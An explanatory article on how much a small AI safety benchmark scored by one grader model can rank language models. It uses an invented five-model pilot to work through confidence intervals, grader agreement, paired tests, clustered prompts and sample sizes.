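# How far a small safety benchmark with one grader can rank models

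## What a pilot safety benchmark measures and what can change its ranking

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts that researchers give to AI language models to measure how often the models produce harmful answers. Most of the prompts ask for something a model should decline, such as a harassing message or instructions for making a weapon. A pilot is a small early version, with a few dozen prompts and a handful of tested models. A grader, usually another language model (most papers call it the "judge"), gives each answer a verdict of harmful or not harmful. A tested model's harmful-response rate is the share of its answers that the grader marks harmful. The pilot ranks the tested models by this rate, lowest first.

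Most safety benchmarks report scores of this type. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, typically single figures without a confidence interval. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, including ones outside safety, and found that statistical testing was rare. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), reports that 16 per cent of the articles in that review included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Without such estimates, readers cannot tell whether a ranking is correct.

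This section and the later ones use an invented pilot as their example. Five models, A to E, each answer the same 60 prompts once, and one grader marks the 300 answers.

| Tested model | Harmful answers out of 60 | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% |
| B | 6 | 10% |
| C | 9 | 15% |
| D | 12 | 20% |
| E | 21 | 35% |

### From a prompt to a place in the ranking

Model C's 15 per cent depends first on which 60 prompts were chosen, and 60 others of the same kind would have been equally suitable. Many teams draw on a public collection such as HarmBench, which holds 400 harmful requests, of which 100 ask for copyrighted text and only 25 concern harassment. A pilot that samples HarmBench uniformly at random therefore gives about a quarter of its weight to copyright, and a model that recites song lyrics but refuses everything else would look fairly unsafe. The common public sets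 for testing jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get round a model's safety training) hold only 100 to 500 prompts, according to the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often cut these sets further, sometimes to 40 or 50 prompts, and in many cases document the selection poorly or not at all.

A language model such as C writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an answer can open only with "I", which begins a refusal and has probability 0.8, or "Sure", which begins a harmful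 answer and has probability 0.2. The harmful opening comes up one time in five at temperature 1 and one time in 17 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the harmful opening never comes up. The random picks come from a number generator that starts from a number called the seed, and changing only the seed can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. A replicate is another answer to the same prompt from the same model under the same settings. The invented pilot has no replicates, so C's count of nine harmful answers is based on one answer to each prompt.

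Most jailbreak studies use temperature 0, also called greedy decoding. Beyer and colleagues object that chatbots do not usually run this way, and that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful content in a significant fraction of sampled answers. Results also depend on less visible settings, such as the template that wraps the user's message, the standing instructions placed before it, and the numerical precision at which the model runs. When Beyer and colleagues varied such settings for one attack on one Llama model, reasonable configurations gave success rates between 71 and 85 per cent.

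The grader then receives the answer with written instructions. For example, Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, runs the whole pipeline on six models, using all 400 HarmBench prompts and collecting one answer to each at temperature 0. The instructions define a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question, and the grader returns a verdict of harmful or not harmful with a short reason. Another team could define harm differently, keep the definition and reword the rest, or pick another grader. According to Beyer and colleagues, some groups train their own classifier, others borrow one or write a custom prompt for a general-purpose model, and a few do not specify their method. Teams also differ on whether the grader sees a complete answer or one cut off at a fixed length. Since the grader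 is usually a language model itself, its output also depends on temperature and seed, so a repeated verdict on the same answer (a regrade) can differ from the first.

Even a simple average, such as nine divided by 60, depends on decisions about how to count the grades. Zhang had to drop the 4.6 per cent of grader outputs that his software could not parse. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a current safety benchmark with a single grader, gives half a point for a partial or evasive answer. In the invented pilot, suppose the grader had returned "unclear" for three more of C's answers. If the team counts them as harmless, C stays at 15 per cent; if it counts them as harmful, C ties with D. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a test of automated safety benchmarks on 26 small language models, found that different reasonable treatments of ambiguous results shifted models' ranks substantially. A plain average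 also gives mild and serious lapses the same weight. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. D and E are 15 points apart and A and B only five, but each pair is one place apart in the ranking.

Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small prompt sets. Attacks can need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, small sets let researchers test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts can be enough when the effect is large. This argument seems right, but it applies much better to the gap between A and E than to the gap between A and B.

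### Standard error, kappa and tau

If the team drew 60 fresh prompts of the same kind, C would probably not produce exactly nine harmful answers again. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data of the same kind would give. Its estimate is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. For yes/no results with a share p of yes, the standard deviation is the square root of p × (1 − p). For C, p is 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.357. Dividing by the square root of 60 gives a standard error of 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, which is almost as large as the five-point gap between C and each of its neighbours, B and D.

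A confidence interval turns this into a range. A 95 per cent interval comes from a rule that, over many repetitions of the study, would catch the unlimited-data score 95 times in 100. The rough rule is two standard errors either way, which for C gives about 6 to 24 per cent. (It works badly for rates near zero, and the next section gives better ones.)

"Data of the same kind" needs a more precise definition. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The calculation above concerns the wider population. Someone who cares only about these 60 prompts can ignore the uncertainty from sampling them and will get a narrower interval, so two models may differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly in general.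 Most readers of a safety ranking presumably want the general claim.

Standard errors describe scores. To compare two graders one needs a measure of agreement, and the obvious one, the percentage of identical verdicts, misleads when almost every answer is safe. Suppose a second grader marks model B's 60 answers:

| | Second grader: harmful | Second grader: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: harmful | 3 | 3 | 6 |
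| First grader: not harmful | 3 | 51 | 54 |
| Total | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The two agree on 54 answers, or 90 per cent. Yet of the nine answers that at least one of them marked harmful, they agree on only three. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. In the form that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give for their study of 21 graders, it reads:

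kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader marks 10 per cent of the answers harmful. If they did so independently, they would both mark an answer harmful 1 per cent of the time and both mark it not harmful 81 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second grader that marked every answer harmless without reading it would also reach 90 per cent agreement, but with a kappa of 0. If each grader had marked half of the answers harmful, 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

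The same pattern appears in real data. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 92 per cent agreement on one of its labels, with a Fleiss's kappa (a relative of Cohen's that allows more than two raters) of only 0.36. But on lopsided data, a few verdicts can change kappa a lot. If the second grader changes one verdict to agree with the first on a fourth harmful answer, kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.57.

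Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models form ten pairs. If one run ranks them A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, D, E, nine pairs match and one differs, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Tau weights every pair equally, so 0.8 might mean that the two worst models changed places or that the two best did. Tau is also coarse with so few models, so it helps to report which pair changed order.

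### Repeatability, robustness and validity

A ranking can be reliable in three senses, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

Repeatability concerns whether a measurement would give the same result again under the same conditions. In the international vocabulary of metrology, JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* lists these as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeats over a short period. For the pilot, this means rerunning the same prompts within days, with the same model versions, temperature, grader and instructions. Because such a check requires records, Yu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to log seeds, settings, access dates and grader versions. Temperature 0 makes repeats more alike but does not guarantee that they match; in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*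 (2026), agreement across five gradings at that setting fell as low as 95.54 per cent.

A ranking is robust if another reasonable set-up would give the same order. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, apply the term to reanalysing the same data with a different model, version or prompt. A pilot's prompts are also a choice, so robustness should cover a fresh draw of prompts too. A ranking that repeats perfectly under one set-up may still not be robust. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five graders re-mark 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had already voted on. The graders' rankings agreed with the human ranking to very different degrees, with tau ranging from 0.17 to 0.89. The material was general chat rather than safety, but the method of comparison is much the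 same.

A ranking is valid if the models with lower scores really are safer. A grader that marked an answer harmful whenever it contained the word "kill" would give the same verdicts every time, but it would also mark an explanation of how to kill a frozen computer process as harmful. Real graders have milder versions of this problem. Norman and colleagues found two that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but favoured an answer because of its position on the page.

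Checking validity requires an outside standard, usually human verdicts. Beyer and colleagues used human verdicts to check published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. They estimated from the published chart that the automated grader scored o1 as refusing correctly 87.5 per cent of the time and Claude 78.9 per cent, a gap too large to attribute to chance. After human checking, the rates were 92 and 90 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang had no human verdicts and notes that disagreement between differently worded instructions does not show which wording is correct.

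Better verdicts would not remove a deeper worry about validity, that the benchmark may not measure a single property. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the HarmBench results of 81 models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* and found that a single tendency to refuse harmful requests predicts the pattern of passes and failures poorly. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests did clearly better. Two models with equal scores may therefore be unsafe in different ways, and how two models rank may depend more on the mix of prompts than on any general property of the models.

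### Why safety pilots are a hard case

These problems affect all benchmarks, but they are worse in safety pilots, first because harmful answers are rare. Stewart and colleagues set aside three of the four datasets they took from HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, because models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items on average. When a model fails three items out of 60, its rank depends on those three answers. In the invented pilot, if four of the 120 verdicts changed, two on A's harmless answers and two on B's harmful ones, A would have five harmful answers and B four, which would reverse their order at the top of the table.

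Those few answers are also likely to be the disputed ones. Graders can usually check answers on a mathematics benchmark against a correct solution, but Beyer and colleagues hold that no universally valid definition of harmfulness exists. They note that even widely used prompt sets include questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, describes safety concepts as normative and dependent on context, which makes satisfactory reliability especially hard to achieve. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models used as graders are also less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm.

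Finally, the models that people most want to compare often have similar scores. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the leading models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score the maximum of 1.00 on the English prompts, so no statistical analysis of those scores can rank one above the other. The other models score between 0.17 and 0.89, a range wide enough for even a rough test to separate the top from the bottom.

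## Too few prompts: confidence intervals and the size of gap they can show

In the invented pilot, models B and C differ by only three harmful answers, and a new draw of 60 prompts could easily close that gap. Whether the pilot supports ranking B above C therefore depends on how much these counts vary between draws.

### The range around one model's rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. If p is a model's harmful-response rate over that population, a single verdict has variance p × (1 − p), and the variances of independent prompts add up. The count over n prompts therefore has n times that variance, and turning the count into a rate divides it by n squared. The square root of what remains is the standard error already worked out for C:

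standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Because n is under the square root, precision is expensive: halving C's standard error of 4.6 points would take 240 prompts.

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve (the normal distribution). With 60 prompts and only a few harmful answers, the bell curve fits badly. The table compares this normal interval with one that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927.

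| Tested model | Harmful answers out of 60 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.5 to 10.5% | 1.7 to 13.7% |
| B | 6 | 2.4 to 17.6% | 4.7 to 20.1% |
| C | 9 | 6.0 to 24.0% | 8.1 to 26.1% |
| D | 12 | 9.9 to 30.1% | 11.8 to 31.8% |
| E | 21 | 22.9 to 47.1% | 24.2 to 47.6% |

A's normal interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. The interval would be even worse for a model with no harmful answers, because the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions.

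They also measured how often each type of interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the 95 per cent normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95 per cent. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95 per cent even in small datasets.

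The shortfall of 2.5 points in the simulation is an average over all rates from 0 to 1, but safety pilots mostly deal with low rates, where it can be much larger. If a model with a true rate of 5 per cent answers 60 prompts, it has a 19 per cent chance of giving at most one harmful answer, in which case the normal interval ends below 5 per cent. Adding up the binomial probabilities shows that the normal interval contains the true rate 81 per cent of the time, and the Wilson interval 97 per cent. The normal interval fails because it computes the standard error from the measured rate, so a count that is low by chance also makes the interval too narrow.

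Wilson's method computes the standard error from each candidate true rate instead, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. This leads to a quadratic equation. For k harmful answers out of n, the solution is:

centre = (k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(k × (n − k) / n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

For B, the centre is 7.92 / 63.84, or 12.4 per cent, and the half-width is 7.7 points. The centre is the rate we would get by adding about two harmful and two harmless answers to the data, which pulls extreme rates towards the middle.

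Two good alternatives are the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval and a Bayesian interval. The exact interval's lower limit is the rate at which six or more harmful answers would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer would. For B, it runs from 3.8 to 20.5 per cent. Such intervals contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. Updating on the data gives a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, whose middle 95 per cent for B runs from 4.7 to 20.2 per cent, almost the same as Wilson's interval.

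Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval is fine when its assumptions hold, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the better intervals take equally little work and perform no worse on large benchmarks. Critics usually object that Bayesian intervals depend on the starting assumption, so the team repeated the simulations with true rates that were not spread evenly. The Bayesian intervals became somewhat too wide in small datasets, but their coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal intervals. Miller recommends the normal interval, but mainly for benchmarks with many questions, so Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument for a 60-prompt pilot.

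### A model with no harmful answers

If a sixth model had a true rate of harmful answers of p, the chance that it would answer all 60 prompts safely would be (1 − p) to the power of 60. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent, so 60 safe answers rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n results with no harm, which here is 3/60, or 5 per cent. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. These bounds are one-sided, while Wilson's two-sided 95 per cent interval for the same result goes up to 6.0 per cent.

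A perfect score on 60 prompts is therefore compatible with one harmful answer in every 21 requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, uses the same reasoning to calculate that an evaluator needs 299 prompts with no harmful answers to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent at the same confidence.

Kaur also measures evidence by comparing how probable the result is under two rival rates of misbehaviour. Getting 60 safe answers out of 60 is 26 times as probable if the true rate is 5 per cent as it is if the rate is 10 per cent, so the result is strong evidence for 5 per cent over 10. It is only 1.35 times as probable at 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it gives almost no help in choosing between those two. Small pilots can therefore show that a model doesn't misbehave often, but they can't show that it almost never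 does, which is usually what people want to know about the most dangerous kinds of request.

### Testing the difference between two models

A common way to compare two models is to check whether their intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. Two intervals fail to overlap only if the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. The uncertainty of a difference is smaller than that sum, because the two errors will often partly cancel. Miller gives the formula for independent samples:

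standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

When two models have equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a gap of 3.92 times each model's standard error, although 2.77 times is enough. For example, the Wilson intervals for models A and D overlap between 11.8 and 13.7 per cent, but the 15-point gap between them has a standard error of 5.9 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 26.5 points, which excludes zero. The interval for the five-point gap between B and C runs from −7 to +17 points, so C could easily be the safer model. With even starting assumptions, the Bayesian probability that C's true rate is higher than B's is roughly four in five.

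These formulas ignore the fact that B and C answered the same prompts. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from any model, and a draw that happens to contain many of them raises both rates together without doing much to the gap. A paired comparison takes the difference on each prompt and computes the standard error from those differences. In Miller's notation, with s for the verdict on a prompt:

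variance of the difference = (Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2 × Cov(s₁, s₂)) / n

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Miller expects this even for unrelated models, and therefore calls the gain in precision free. Suppose B's and C's verdicts line up like this:

| | C: harmful | C: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: harmful | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B: not harmful | 5 | 49 | 54 |
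| Total | 9 | 51 | 60 |

The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is about 0.5. The standard error of the gap falls from 6.0 to 4.4 points, and the interval narrows to between −3.5 and +13.5 points, which still includes zero.

The standard paired test for yes/no verdicts is McNemar's. It leaves out the 53 prompts on which the models got the same verdict, because only the seven discordant prompts, where one model failed and the other did not, carry information about which is worse. If the models were equally unsafe, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to count against either, like a coin toss. Under the exact form of the test, the probability that seven tosses would split at least as unevenly as two to five is 45 per cent, so the data give no good reason to rank B above C.

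No arrangement of the verdicts could have separated B and C. The most favourable case is that C failed the six prompts that B failed and three others, which leaves three discordant prompts, all against C. If the two models were equally likely to fail, three discordant prompts would all go against the same model 25 per cent of the time. The same holds for A and B and for C and D, which are also three answers apart. A paired test therefore cannot separate three of the four neighbouring pairs in the pilot's ranking at the 5 per cent level.

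D and E are nine answers apart, and whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how many prompts both models fail. If they fail ten of the same prompts (a correlation of about 0.5), the discordant prompts split 2 to 11 and the exact p-value is 0.02. If they share only four failures, about as many as chance would produce, the split is 8 to 17 and the p-value is 0.11. The published rates are 20 and 35 per cent in both cases, so a reader can't tell which applies unless the team releases its prompt-by-prompt verdicts.

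Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version of McNemar's test, which textbooks usually advise for small samples, is needlessly cautious. They computed how often each version raises a false alarm when there is no difference, across 9,595 combinations of sample size, underlying rate and strength of pairing. With 35 to 60 pairs and a nominal limit of 5 per cent, the exact test raised false alarms 2.1 per cent of the time on average. A test that stays so far below its limit also misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It averaged 3.7 per cent at those sample sizes and never went above 5 per cent in any combination. The choice of version can change whether a result is significant. In a medical study of 21 children,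 with discordant pairs split one to seven, the exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039. For B and C, the exact p-value is 0.45 and the mid-p value is 0.29, so the conclusion is the same.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that does most of these calculations, including Wilson and exact intervals, paired tests and sample sizes. It takes a table with one row per prompt and model. For McNemar's test, it uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version above. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both, so a pilot team would do better to compute the mid-p value itself, which it can do in a spreadsheet.

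An interval for the paired gap is harder to get right. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired data and found that normal and bootstrap intervals covered the true difference far too rarely in small samples. A Bayesian model that estimates both rates and their correlation did much better, and they have published the code for it.

### Paraphrases and variants count for less

The formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent. Many safety sets break this assumption because they often include several versions of one scenario, with the wording or a detail changed. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so five versions carry less information than five separate scenarios.

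Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For each cluster (a scenario with all its variants), the analyst adds up the differences between each verdict and the model's overall rate. The analyst then squares these cluster totals, adds the squares, divides by n squared and takes the square root. Suppose the pilot's 60 prompts were 12 scenarios in five wordings each, and that C's nine harmful answers came from two scenarios, five from one and four from the other. The cluster totals are then 4.25 and 3.25 for those two scenarios and −0.75 for each of the other ten. The clustered standard error is 9.8 points, more than twice the 4.6 from the simple formula. For a paired comparison, the same calculation applies to the differences between the two models' verdicts.

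Miller found that the correction varied widely across real benchmarks. It multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and by 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The factor was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect by having a small mathematics model solve sets of 100 problems, drawing each kind of set 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95 per cent interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

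Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With five variants per cluster and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 60 prompts give as much information as 20 independent ones. Qiu measured a correlation of about 0.74 for his templates, after averaging 16 attempts per problem. Single yes/no verdicts are noisier, so they would give a lower correlation, and paraphrased harmful requests may behave differently from arithmetic problems.

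Looser groupings reduce the effective number of prompts much less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the project accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in results for a typical system, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Harm categories such as fraud or harassment probably resemble projects more than templates, though Qiu has no data on this. Keeping the same mix of prompts in every sample can also remove much of the problem. When he drew mathematics problems from a random 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, ordinary intervals contained the true value 58 per cent of the time, but when every draw had the same mix, they contained it 99 per cent of the time. A safety team that wants to compare rounds of testing should therefore fix the number of prompts per category.

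Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters, which is a problem for pilots. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to Miller's, raised Qiu's coverage with ten templates from 51 to 85 per cent, still well short of 95. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered normal intervals covered too rarely in small datasets, while a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster performed well. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar prompts and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage on his single-attempt scores to between 93 and 98 per cent. A new pilot usually has no earlier results to use, so the simplest precaution is to write 60 different scenarios from the start.

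### How many prompts a given gap needs

Before running a pilot, a team can work out how many prompts it needs. It has to fix the smallest gap it wants to detect, the significance level (the false-alarm rate it will accept) and the power (the chance of detecting the gap if it is real). With a two-sided level of 5 per cent, the measured gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for the number of prompts gives:

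n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. For rates of 10 and 15 per cent in an unpaired comparison, V is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175. Dividing V by the square of the gap, 0.05², and multiplying by 7.85 gives 683 prompts per model. In a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' verdicts, V falls to 0.110 and the number of prompts needed falls to 347. The table gives the results for wider gaps, with one answer per prompt.

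| True rates | Gap | Prompts per model, unpaired | Prompts, paired (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 683 | 347 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 197 | 103 |
| 10% and 30% | 20 points | 59 | 32 |

The figure of 32 is optimistic. The normal approximation is again poor with so few prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 is close to the highest possible for two models with failure rates of 10 and 30 per cent. It requires the other model to fail on almost every prompt that the safer model fails on.

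Reading the table from number of prompts to gap gives the pilot's minimum detectable difference. Starting from a rate of 10 per cent, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level, 60 prompts can detect a gap of about 20 points without pairing and about 14 points with it. If B and C really had rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the pilot would have roughly a 13 per cent chance of finding a significant difference in an unpaired comparison and a 21 per cent chance in a paired one. All 400 HarmBench prompts would be enough to detect that five-point gap in a paired comparison, but only if the prompts were independent, and would not be enough in an unpaired one. With five variants per scenario and a within-scenario correlation of 0.5 in the differences, the number of prompts needed for the paired comparison would rise from 347 to 1,041.

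Miller's own example asks for a gap of three points and arrives at 969 questions, from which he suggests that new benchmarks should hold at least 1,000. There seems to be a slip in the arithmetic. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models with equal variance, which halves the variance of the difference, but he reduces it only by a third. With the full reduction the answer is about 727. His example also uses finely graded scores with no randomness in the answers, so yes/no verdicts may need more prompts than either figure. (His formula has a further term for that randomness, which shrinks when each model answers each prompt several times.)

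Large benchmarks can also fail to separate models with adjacent ranks. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. He had only overall scores, so he could not compare the models question by question. Such a paired analysis might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

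### When the benchmark is the whole population

Some teams object that their benchmark has no sampling error to report, because everyone runs the same fixed list of 60 prompts. They are right if the claim is only about those prompts. B gave six harmful answers to them and C gave nine, at least as the grader marked them. A developer who reruns the list after every update to check for new failures doesn't need to allow for other prompts, and neither does a regulator whose rules name 60 specific forbidden requests.

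Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind the NIST summary. They use 22 models and three public benchmarks to show that accuracy on the fixed list (benchmark accuracy) and accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy) need different intervals. The ordinary interval suits generalized accuracy but, as NIST explains, is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

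The narrower interval still has to allow for randomness in the answers. At a temperature above 0, C might give eight or eleven harmful answers to the same 60 prompts on another run. To estimate this variation, the team needs several answers per prompt, and the pilot has only one. The team can report the counts as a record of one run but can't calculate the correct narrower interval for them.

In an intermediate case, the team draws its 60 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 and wants to know only how the models would score on those 400. The sample then covers 15 per cent of the population, so the usual finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 0.85. This lowers C's standard error only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.2 points.

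The wider claim, that B is less likely than C to comply with harmful requests of this kind, covers prompts that aren't on the list, so the full prompt-sampling error applies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, makes the general point that people report benchmark scores because they expect them to hold beyond the particular items. A team that treats its benchmark as the whole population and then recommends B as the safer model has switched to the wider claim.

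The interval can still be too narrow for the wider claim, because it assumes that the prompts are a random draw from the population in question. Safety researchers usually write or select prompts by hand, often looking for ones they expect to cause trouble. The interval then describes what would happen if the same people chose prompts again in the same way. It doesn't account for how ordinary users phrase their requests. Kaur lists as a separate requirement that the test inputs represent the conditions of real use, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not help meet it.

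## More answers per prompt, seeds and temperature

A team without time to write more prompts can run the same 60 prompts on each model several times. Averaging the runs removes much of the randomness in the answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from sampling only those 60 prompts.

### Variance between prompts and within a prompt

Each prompt has its own probability x of getting a harmful answer from B. The between-prompt variance is the variance of x across all prompts. The within-prompt variance is the average of x × (1 − x), which is the variance of a single verdict on a given prompt. Together they make up the variance of one verdict on a randomly drawn prompt, which for B is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. With K answers to each of n prompts, only the within-prompt part shrinks as K grows:

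variance of the rate = (between + within / K) / n

Suppose B answers harmfully every time on 5 per cent of prompts, 40 per cent of the time on another 12.5 per cent, and never on the rest. Its overall rate of harmful answers is then 10 per cent, with a between-prompt variance of 0.06 and a within-prompt variance of 0.03.

| Design | Answers from B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts, one answer each | 60 | 3.9 points |
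| 60 prompts, three answers each | 180 | 3.4 points |
| 60 prompts, unlimited answers | unlimited | 3.2 points |
| 180 prompts, one answer each | 180 | 2.2 points |

Treating the 180 answers from three runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 3.4. Miller warns against this pooling. The simplest correct method is to average the verdicts on each prompt, then compute the standard error from the 60 averages.

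For the same number of answers, new prompts are always at least as good as replicates, because they reduce both the between-prompt and the within-prompt variance. Replicates are useful when new prompts are expensive, for instance when a chemist has to write and check each one, or when no more exist. They are also useful when the claim concerns only the 60 prompts on the list. The between-prompt variance then doesn't count, and B's standard error is 2.2 points with one answer per prompt and 1.3 with three. To calculate this standard error, the team needs the within-prompt variance, which it can estimate from K ≥ 2 answers per prompt by multiplying each prompt's harmful share by its harmless share and by K / (K − 1), then averaging over all prompts.

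Miller recommends raising K, the number of answers per prompt, until the within-prompt variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. For B, three answers reduce the within-prompt part to 0.01, compared with 0.06 between prompts, so more answers would help little. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the within-prompt variance is twice the between-prompt variance. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. He also notes that when the whole answer is a single token, the evaluator can read its probability directly and doesn't need repeated answers. This doesn't help with harmful requests, where the verdict depends on a full answer.

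Replicates do more for a paired comparison, because pairing cancels much of the between-prompt variance, while the two models' within-prompt variances add up because their answers are sampled independently. If C's within-prompt variance is 0.04 and the correlation between the two models' verdicts is 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, the variance of the difference on one prompt is 0.11, of which 0.07 is within-prompt. With three answers per prompt, the number of prompts needed to detect a five-point gap falls from 347 to about 200, but the number of answers needed from each model rises from 347 to about 600. With only the pilot's 60 prompts, even unlimited replicates would leave a standard error of 2.6 points, and a measured gap of five points would just miss significance.

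In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both parts of the variance on more than 100,000 pairs of models, calling the part between prompts data noise and the part within a prompt prediction noise. Prediction noise was larger in most paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, an unpaired comparison with one answer per task needs a gap of 11 points for significance, while using both pairing and averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang found that the success rates on individual questions fit a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall rate. Under that distribution, exactly half of the variance is within-prompt, so B's within-prompt variance would be 0.045 instead of 0.03.

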